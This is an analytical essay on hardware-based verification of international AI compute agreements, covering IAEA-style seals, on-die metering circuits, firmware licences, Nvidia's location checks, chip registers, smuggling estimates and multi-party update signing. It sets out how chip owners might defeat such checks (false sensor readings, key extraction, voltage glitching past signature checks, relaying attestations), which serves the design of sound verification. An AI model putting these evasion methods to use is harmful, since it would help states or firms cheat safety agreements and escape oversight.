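IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about four and a half days per verification. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators in sealed GB200 trays would have 25,000 seals, about as many as the IAEA verifies worldwide in a year. Sealing whole racks instead would reduce the number to 1,389, which is one reason to accept the drawbacks of a larger enclosure.

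The agency's equipment addresses some of the weaknesses that Johnston and colleagues described. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors can check a new passive seal on the spot, whereas they often had to send the older type back to headquarters. A new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities by mid-2025. At five facilities, a curtain of laser light detects anyone who enters a storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every container in it. Software now helps review camera footage at seven Canadian sites.

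Remote monitoring has been especially useful in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time. This figure shows that sealed electronics can run reliably for years in difficult places, but it doesn't measure how well they resist attack.

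No state is publicly known to have secretly defeated the IAEA's seals to divert declared material to a weapon. This is the strongest counter-example to the seal tests, and it suggests that weak seals can still deter cheating when cameras, accounts and visits back them up. It does not prove this, because a successful diversion might remain secret and states have had other options. Iraq's weapons programme before 1991 relied largely on undeclared sites and activities, the equivalent of undeclared accelerators.

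In December 2002 North Korea openly removed the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The following month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Other governments knew about the breach immediately and had almost four years to respond before the test, but the seals could not stop North Korea. A state that openly left an AI agreement could start a large training run the same day and finish it within months, so the same warning would give other governments less time to respond.

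In Iran, nuclear inspectors lost access to their seals. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that the agency's first aim on returning would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Before US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, and it had not told the agency how much survived the attacks or where it was. Inspectors could quickly resolve part of that uncertainty if they found the seals intact, but they first had to reach them. A seal that reported remotely could have provided some information sooner, but if its signal had stopped, the agency could not have known whether the cause was tampering, a power cut or a bomb.

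## Redesigning the chip or its firmware instead

Every retrofit described so far separates the accelerator from the device that checks it, so the owner's engineers can reroute a cable between them, feed the device a false reading or remove it. A circuit on the accelerator's own die would remove most of this weakness, and new firmware could do nearly as well by using processors already on the die. Retrofits are worth their drawbacks only if these alternatives would arrive too late or need help that the chip's designer refuses to give.

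### What a circuit on the die would gain

A network card can record what an accelerator sends, but it has to get the number of operations the accelerator performs from somewhere else. A circuit on the die could count them, because it would have direct access to the chip's instructions and memory. The owner could not unplug this circuit, and an attacker would need laboratory equipment to change its signals, because they would travel along microscopic wires inside the silicon.

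Such a circuit can be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie that scatters small security blocks across the die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes, and controls some logic that the chip needs to work. Ten thousand blocks would take up fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker who disabled one block would still face the other 9,999. However, the blocks are exposed all over the chip, whereas a single guarantee processor can sit behind one protective boundary.

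A circuit spread throughout the chip would also be hard for outsiders to audit and hard to adapt to other types of accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the verification functions to a dedicated block, whose design the manufacturer could publish while keeping the rest of the chip's design secret.

The guarantee processor could also be placed in the memory. Major HBM makers, including Samsung, are trying to add processors to their memory so that some calculations can be done without moving the data out of it. A guarantee processor there could take snapshots of a model and repeat random samples of the accelerator's work. All leading accelerators use HBM, so one design might suit several of them. But this would also require new silicon, so it wouldn't help with chips already in use.

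### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne's 2025 estimate for integrated hardware has two parts:

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Add the circuit to all leading accelerator designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Wait for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The first row is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Petrie and Aarne relied partly on reports that a major change takes about three years from design to launch. The second row comes from Epoch AI's data on successive generations of Nvidia chips, and counts from the launch of the new generation.

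The timeline starts only when the manufacturer begins work. If that happened in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a separate estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. From the same start date, that would mean mid-2032 to late 2034.

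Old chips lose importance because the total grows so quickly. The Epoch AI figure that Petrie and Aarne used has the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. If nobody retires any chips, the share that today's chips make up after *n* years is:

1 ÷ 2.3^*n*

The table compares that rate with a faster and a slower one.

| Total computing power doubles every | Today's chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
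|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 months | 43% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 20 months | 66% | 44% | 29% | 19% |

The computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, though the stock of chips need not grow as fast. The slowest rate shows the effect of a slump in construction. Petrie and Aarne think growth might slow after 2030, when the chips would start to need a significant fraction of all electricity.

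These percentages make redesign look quicker than it is, because manufacturers would keep selling unmodified chips until the new design was ready. At the ten-month doubling rate, the total computing power of chips without the circuit would be 2.3 times today's if the design work took one year, and 28 times today's if it took four. Only a retrofit could cover those chips, and one that arrived in the meantime would have far more of them to cover than one that arrived now.

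Even if existing chips fell to 8 percent of the world's computing power, their owners could still break a treaty that fixed a limit at 10^26 operations. Performing that many operations in six months takes roughly 6,300 accelerators, only 0.03 percent of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. Waiting for old chips to be replaced works better if states mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, since a country with only old chips would soon fall behind.

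### The flexHEG roadmap

Petrie and Aarne proposed a faster route in 2025, in the form of a $10–100 million programme that an outside group could run. It would combine a tamper-evident enclosure with an interlock in the network card. The work falls into four projects:

| Project | Main result | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Existing seals, locks and cameras adapted to AI data centres | 2–10 person-years |
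| Guarantee processor | A review of current network cards and an open design for a new processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of computation | A way to describe each operation and check that it took place | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks | Programs that decide whether the recorded work obeyed a rule | At least 14 person-years |

That adds up to at least 52–92 person-years, not counting the work of combining and installing the parts. If a person-year cost $300,000, the staff would cost about $16–28 million, so the bottom of the budget range looks too low.

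Petrie and Aarne consider the record of computation the most significant potential breakthrough. Software would declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer to another chip, as the accelerator performed it. The guarantee processor would read some of the data from memory, repeat a small part of the calculation and compare the results. The declarations would form a graph of the steps that produced each piece of data. A program could search the graph for evidence of training and sign its conclusion, without any auditor having to examine the developer's code.

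As the earlier example with 100,000 accelerators showed, a full graph would quickly become too large to store in one place, so the guarantee processors would have to summarise it together. Petrie and Aarne also leave open whether the data a processor reads from memory would be trustworthy, which is the same weakness a plug-in card has.

On the timings mentioned earlier, the enclosure would be usable between April 2026 and April 2028, and the whole system between April 2027 and April 2029. This assumes that a fully funded programme started as soon as the report came out and that integration was easy. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because they expected massive data-centre construction between 2025 and 2030 and thought later AI development might still use the same buildings and chips.

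As of December 2026, the separate parts are still at an early stage. Lucid Computing plans to test its programmable network card on two servers, and TamperSec has published no test results for its enclosure. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed on-chip metering, a group that includes flexHEG, as plausible but without working prototypes. Large-scale deployment of the full design by the end of 2027 is therefore very unlikely. An enclosure made from ordinary seals and cameras could still meet its target, but the seal tests described earlier suggest it would need frequent, skilled inspections.

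Work on a retrofit would still be useful if chip designers later took over. Petrie and Aarne expect that the designers could reuse the processor design and the checking software in other parts of the accelerator. An outside project could also settle whether automatic checks work at all before a manufacturer committed to building them into a new chip.

### Security features in new chips

Manufacturers are already adding protection to new chips for commercial reasons. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks encrypt every bus and extend one trusted environment across 72 accelerators. If that encryption protects the NVLink cables, the verifier could use simpler enclosures that seal the chips or trays separately, without adding equipment to encrypt 900 gigabytes per second or more. The verifier would still need assurance that the encryption was on and that the owner had no copy of the keys.

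The same feature would make some retrofits harder. A device on the NVLink cables of a Rubin rack would receive encrypted data, so it could measure the traffic's volume and timing but not check its contents. Encryption also does not limit or count the accelerator's work.

AMD's new Versal TR chips protect against physical attack more directly. AMD bonds a second die to the back of the main die, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Sensors in this protection die can detect an attack through the back of the silicon, and the chip will not start if someone has removed the protection die or tampered with it. Other circuits detect disturbances in the supply voltage, including ones that affect two power supplies at once.

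AMD announced the chips in November 2026. It expects to provide the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. The press release gives a maximum of 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of the H100's rate, so the chips are not replacements for data-centre accelerators. Putting the same protection on a large accelerator would create the cooling problem described earlier, because the heat usually leaves through the back of the die, where the extra layer would sit.

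The chips might be more useful inside a retrofit. They combine general-purpose processors with programmable logic, and AMD lists data-centre networking as one of their intended markets. A designer could try one as the guarantee processor in a network card, where it would have to resist tampering by the building's owner but would not need an accelerator's speed. AMD sells standard versions with the same connections, so prototyping could begin before the protected chips arrive. Nobody has published a design of this kind. The verifier would also still have to trust how AMD made the chip.

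Other built-in protections have done less well against people with physical access to the hardware. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) recounts how, in 2025, researchers with such access cheaply defeated the latest confidential-computing protections from all three major chipmakers. The vendors reply that physical access is outside their threat model, the set of attacks they designed the protections to resist. Schneier argues that the protections should guard against exactly this kind of access.

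The vendors' reply does not answer the objection in the case of a treaty, because the owner of the chips also controls the building. Petrie and Aarne think software that relies on confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. For agreements between states, they suggest using it while better hardware is being developed, together with tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence agencies that look for attempts to cheat.

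### Licences in the firmware

Unlike a new circuit, new firmware could be installed on existing chips. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia accelerator contains 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. One of them, the GPU System Processor, communicates with the server's CPU and has access to the whole accelerator, including its memory controllers. Firmware on this processor could have much of the access that a new circuit on the die would have.

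It could also enforce limits through periodic licences, in four steps:

1. The manufacturer or a regulator signs a licence that states the oldest firmware version it allows.
2. The owner loads the licence into the accelerator. No internet connection is necessary, and a one-way link can carry the licence in without letting any data out.
3. The firmware checks the signature and version, then starts a clock or a counter of the chip's use.
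4. When the licence runs out, the accelerator stops working until it receives another.

The issuer could hold back the next licence until auditors had evidence that the previous work followed the rules. Confidential computing could supply that evidence. Petrie and Aarne point out that combining licensing with confidential computing could support promises about future use without changing the hardware.

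The longer a licence lasts, the more computation an owner could do after leaving an agreement. The table assumes 100,000 accelerators that each sustain 10^15 operations per second, and an owner that leaves just after receiving a licence.

| Length of licence | Operations possible before the accelerators stop | Renewals per accelerator each year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 | 4 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 12 |
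| 7 days | 6.0 × 10^25 | 52 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 | 365 |

The accelerators could complete seven runs of 10^26 operations on a 90-day licence, but a seven-day licence would expire and stop them before they finished one. A data centre ten times larger would need licences of about a day for the same protection. However, frequent renewals are a burden, and a fault in the system that issues them could halt every accelerator in the building.

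Limiting the number of operations instead of the time would avoid some renewals, but an owner could leave accelerators idle and save their allowances for a large run later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports on use to prevent this. To reassure owners, the designers could also include a slower basic mode that nobody can revoke, but the verifier could not fix a security flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation.

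Chips already in use pose a further problem for licensing, because an accelerator with its original firmware does not check for a licence and will keep running if the owner never installs the update. Rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to older firmware, helps only after the update is installed. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable way to confirm the firmware version on every accelerator. A capable owner might also use the voltage disturbances mentioned earlier to bypass the signature check and run the chip without a licence.

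Nvidia would have to sign the new firmware, but it has publicly opposed the idea. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports the company's position that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", since hackers could use them too. This concern still applies to a publicly known licensing scheme, even though it would not be a secret backdoor. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to cheats, and blocking the delivery of licences could shut down a competitor's data centre.

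### Nvidia's location checks

Software has already reached far more accelerators than any of the retrofits have. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a free service that monitors data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the service to prove where those chips are. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it already covered more than 100,000 accelerators at the time. That is about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's count of frontier chips worldwide.

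In December 2025, Nvidia described the service as optional and still under development, and stressed that it could not alter a chip's settings. It became generally available the following May. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records are now used in audits by the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery rather than rely on the software alone.

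Nvidia's technical description from May 2026 divides the work between two kinds of data. A small program on each server reports readings such as power use, temperature, memory activity and the condition of the NVLink connections. Once a day, or on demand, the service also checks the chip's integrity:

1. The program asks the accelerator for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The accelerator signs them with a key that Nvidia certified.
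3. A remote Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware.
4. The owner's dashboard shows whether the chip passed.

The readings resemble those that Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work, but the program that sends them runs on the owner's server. Its code is public, which helps owners confirm that it does not collect their models or data, but would also help an owner write a version that sends false readings. The signature on the firmware measurements is harder to forge, though it does not show what the accelerator is computing.

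Older chips get less protection. The service can monitor Hopper accelerators such as the H100, but it offers the signed integrity check only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But Hopper chips can sign statements about their identity, and *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that favours compulsory location checks, cites a demonstration of such checks on an H100. Support for older chips may therefore depend more on Nvidia's choices than on the hardware.

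### How a chip can prove where it is

The method most often proposed for location checks uses the time that a signal takes to travel. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes a trusted "landmark" server that sends a message to the chip and waits for a signed reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

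maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server one millisecond after the server sent its request, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away along the fibre. A reply from a chip 3,000 kilometres away would take at least 30 milliseconds through fibre, and 20 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Several servers can narrow down the location, and fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

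The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, which corresponds to roughly one millisecond of delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best-case figure of 20 miles from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to distinguish its declared data centre from a secret one across the same city.

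The location check also depends on the chip's key staying inside the chip. It locates whatever holds the key, so a state that extracted the key could answer from an approved site while the chip ran elsewhere. The 2025 attacks therefore matter for location checks as well as for confidential computing.

For many chips, the main obstacle to adding location checks is a decision by the manufacturer. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work for Nvidia. But in March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's trade association called the demands of a bill that would require location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet the bill's requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip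 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory makes his account more plausible.

Location checks could help with a problem that was common with ignition interlocks, which many drivers never had fitted. A register of chips with verified locations would make it harder to keep undeclared accelerators, and inspectors would know where to find the declared ones. It would not show who was using a chip over the internet or whether they were training a model. Finding that out would still require an interlock, a network tap or a power meter.

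Owners may accept the checks if they get something in return. An executive at one of Nvidia's resellers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval to buy chips. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to that company, but the software could not switch off accelerators the company already owns.

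## Who would install the devices and who would trust them

Somebody has to put a verification device on the right accelerators, and both the owner and the verifier have to accept it. Suppose two rival states agree to fit a network card with a guarantee processor to every accelerator in their data centres. Most of the steps below come from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie:

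1. The states draw up a register of the accelerators that need a card.
2. A factory makes the guarantee processors while representatives of both sides watch, and a separate organisation tests them.
3. The cards travel in tamper-evident packaging. Overseers assign them to customers at random, so an attacker who had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it.
4. Technicians fit each card and record which accelerator it serves.
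5. The accelerator's maker supplies the keys and technical information the card needs.
6. When a device fails, a trusted facility destroys it.

The fourth step alone would be a large job. If each tray held four accelerators and one team could fit devices to eight trays a day, 2,500 teams would need about 250 working days to cover the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. The owner's technicians know the servers best, but a verifier would want to watch them work, given the example of the dishonest tachograph workshops.

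### Counting the chips

In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie expected that a census could fairly easily find nearly all the relevant chips. A small number of multinational companies own most of them, house them in large data centres and must keep records for export controls.

Smuggling makes this less likely for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's.

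The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left the legal supply chain, and Epoch AI assumed that such cases cover about a quarter of the total. It also estimated the total from the number of sellers in China and the size of their sales. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, although some of the same cases went into both. Trade records also point to missing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

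A register that missed these chips would be a poor basis for a limit on training, because even the low estimate is 46 times the roughly 6,300 accelerators needed to perform 10^26 operations in six months.

Legally purchased chips can be hard to count too. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents accelerators to Chinese customers. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but in late 2025 Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia was checking one of its own customers, so a treaty would need a more independent auditor.

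### Keeping the device with its chip

New accelerators are easiest to divert before anyone installs them. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a visit by US export officials to a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024. The officials found advanced chips still in their boxes and took this as a sign that the chips might be going to China. Owners of accelerators already in use, however, may have had years to alter them. Inspectors would have to examine each one before sealing it, because a seal would also protect any alteration already inside.

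After installation, the owner could still try to separate the device from the accelerator, and Chinese workshops have shown that even the processor can be moved to another board. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card in late 2023, workshops removed the processors and memory chips from these cards and soldered them to new boards that fitted more easily into servers. Some later boards had twice the original memory. An inspector who had registered the old boards would still have found every serial number, even though the processors were in use elsewhere. Because workshops adapted a gaming card for servers, these conversions also complicate Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that an agreement could probably exempt consumer chips.

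The register therefore has to identify the die. Recent Nvidia accelerators contain a secret key for signing attestations. A technician could store the matching public key in the guarantee processor, which would then send the accelerator a new random number at unpredictable moments and check the signed reply. This would expose a substitute accelerator. However, the owner could move the real one to another room and relay the messages, so only a sealed enclosure could show that the accelerator's data still passed through the card. Older accelerators without such a key would depend entirely on the enclosure.

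Nvidia certifies these keys, so the verifier would need Nvidia's help to tell genuine chips from imitations. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components around an accelerator, so its main designer would not have to approve every firmware change. Still, getting the manufacturer's consent could be harder than developing the technology. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may stop a verification scheme before technical limits do.

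Repairs give the owner another chance to take working accelerators off the register. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, ten data centres with 100,000 accelerators each would have about 135,000 hardware-related interruptions a year. If a tenth of these ended with a scrapped accelerator, 13,500 would leave the register annually. An owner who falsely reported another 6,750 as scrapped, and kept them, would have enough for a run of 10^26 operations within a year. This is why Aarne and Petrie want a trusted facility to destroy failed devices. They also suggest that devices log when they are switched off, so that inspectors can ask the owner to explain each gap.

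### China's questions about the H20

The owner may fear that a verifier's device contains a means of spying or an off switch, and the verifier may fear that the owner has planted a weakness in the device. A dispute in 2025 showed how damaging the owner's fear can be even when nobody has produced evidence of a backdoor.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful accelerator that the company made to comply with US export rules. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited calls in the US Congress for compulsory tracking, as well as unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely was mature. Nvidia had to explain the alleged risks and submit supporting documents, though Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor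 Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and within a week its chief security officer published a longer reply. The reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control and a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It accepts monitoring software that users choose to run. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined confidence in it.

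The reply did not settle the matter. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. Besides addressing security concerns, China may have wanted to help its own chipmakers.

China could not check Nvidia's denial because the chip's design is proprietary. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) adds that the security officer who wrote the reply had worked on cybersecurity for the US government, which was unlikely to reassure Beijing. A verification device that could disable accelerators would openly have the power that China suspected Nvidia of hiding, and China would still want to know who could use it.

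### Designs that rivals could inspect

One response is to publish the design of the guarantee processor. The American think tank IFP proposes a three-year open development programme, costing about $30 million, so that outside researchers could look for backdoors from the start. Aarne and Petrie suggest that existing open projects could supply parts, including the OpenTitan security chip and the seL4 operating system kernel. They distrust commercial designs because manufacturers rush products to market and buyers cannot easily judge their security.

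A published design can still contain a subtle weakness. Some researchers have suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states design some components together and justify every choice to one another. They consider this especially important for the enclosure, because mathematical proofs are much less useful for physical defences than for software.

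The FPGAs described earlier would also be easier to inspect, because irregularities stand out in their repetitive structure. The owner and verifier could make a flaw planted at the factory even harder to exploit by loading one of several configurations that do the same job in different ways.

If a device instead compares the outputs of processors from different makers, the choice of rule matters:

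| Rule | What one dishonest processor can do | What two dishonest processors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two processors must agree | Stop the accelerator | Approve anything |
| Two out of three must agree | Nothing on its own | Approve anything or stop the accelerator |

With two processors, each bloc could prevent the other from approving forbidden work, but could also stop the other's accelerators. A third processor removes that power only if its maker is independent of both blocs. Both blocs also have to trust the enclosure around whatever compares the processors' outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures made by different blocs.

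They also consider letting each bloc make the enclosures for its rival's accelerators, which would give both a reason to make them strong. They advise against doing the same with guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips. Cankaya and colleagues avoid jointly trusted processors, but their device works at the edge of a data centre and cannot monitor or stop an individual accelerator.

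### Checking how the chips were made

A sound design is of little use if the factory secretly changes it. Aarne and Petrie propose dismantling and imaging a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker has corrupted 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one of them is 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1,000). If the attacker has corrupted 100, the chance is about 10 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would mean dismantling 3 percent of all devices. Dismantling that many might be affordable for guarantee processors, but not for the accelerators they monitor.

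The calculation assumes that analysts recognise a corrupted chip when they examine it. An attacker can alter the chemical impurities that control a transistor's behaviour without changing its visible shape, so the chip may look correct in an ordinary image. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose top level includes destructive tests of sample hardware. The scheme's proposers did not yet consider that level technically or organisationally feasible.

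*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the silicon or the package, or hide a flaw in a circuit design that the chipmaker buys from another company.

Earlier experiments in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) support this. They covered more than 60 chip layouts and four kinds of hidden circuit that a factory might add. Every existing defence left the chips vulnerable, and some did not work at all. The experiments used three open-source processor designs, so publishing a design does not protect chips made from it against tampering.

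Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose failure would matter most. A guarantee processor would be one of those chips, and it would be much simpler to examine than an accelerator. They also propose neutral bodies that could inspect production without revealing manufacturers' secrets. Such a body would need less access than one that inspected AI developers' code, but both blocs would still have to accept its staff and methods. Factory inspections would not catch a backdoor in the approved design, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for checks on the design as well as the finished chip.

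### Who may approve an update

The guarantee processor also needs updates to repair flaws and change the rules it checks. Petrie and Aarne propose that it accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it. The processor could store a public key for each of n parties and install an update only if it carried valid signatures from at least k of them. Any n − k + 1 parties could then block an update by refusing to sign it.

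The table assumes five parties: two from one bloc, two from a rival bloc and one neutral country. It also assumes that each has a 5 percent chance of being unreachable when an urgent repair is needed and a 5 percent chance of having had its key stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required (k) | Parties needed to block | Power of a two-member bloc acting alone | Chance that an urgent repair is delayed | Chance that a thief can approve an update |
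|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Approve anything | Almost zero | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | Approve anything | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | Neither approve nor block | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | Block anything | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | Block anything, as can any single party | 23% | Almost zero |

Requiring four signatures to change the rules looks sensible, because neither bloc could then impose a change with only the neutral country's support. The drawback is that the signers could deadlock. On a device that only verifies, a blocked update would leave the old rules in force, along with any flaw the update would have fixed.

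Blocking a licence renewal is more serious because it stops accelerators. No number of required signatures can guarantee a bloc's renewals while also letting its rival withhold them. If renewals needed four signatures, either bloc could shut down its rival's data centres by refusing to sign. If they needed two, each bloc could renew its own licences forever, so the licences would restrain neither bloc. If they needed three, the neutral country would decide whenever the blocs disagreed.

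Who the parties are matters as much as how many there are. The Clipper Chip's designers split each decryption key between two US government agencies, which did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government. Chip designers could also bypass the threshold, since they normally have the authority to sign firmware on their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests revoking keys to prevent abuse of this authority. Petrie and Aarne would also allow an update to change the rules for approving later updates, so such an update should need at least as many signatures as any other.

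### Would an off switch make conflict less likely?

The best reason to give a device the power to disable accelerators is that it would take away the advantage of leaving an agreement suddenly. If a state's accelerators would stop working when their licences ran out, its rivals would have less reason to start racing at the first sign of trouble. IFP adds that such hardware could protect owners from sabotage by checking that a training job matches the developer's specification and that nobody has altered it.

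Nvidia objects that a switch is itself a target. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several guarantee processors makes it more likely that an attacker can compromise one and use it to disrupt the accelerator. An enclosure that destroyed its contents after a break-in would give saboteurs a strong reason to trigger it, because 100,000 accelerators in GB200 racks cost about $5.6 billion at $4 million a rack. Licences could also make a crisis worse. A state that expected its rival to block the next renewal might leave the agreement early and start training while its current licences were still valid.

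A switch triggered by remote command could stop a data centre in seconds, leaving its owner no time to object. A 30-day licence would give a wrongly accused owner up to a month to negotiate, but a cheat could keep training for just as long. Shorter licences would limit cheating more but leave less time to resolve a false accusation.

The sabotage objection is therefore strongest against a remote or destructive switch that one government controls. The H20 dispute suggests a rival would refuse such a switch. The objection is much weaker against a device that can only withhold a signature from a certificate, because an attacker who corrupted the device could raise a false alarm but could not stop any work. Whether that device is enough depends on the penalty for cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how governments would respond to a violation, or how the United States and China would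 check each other's domestic enforcement.
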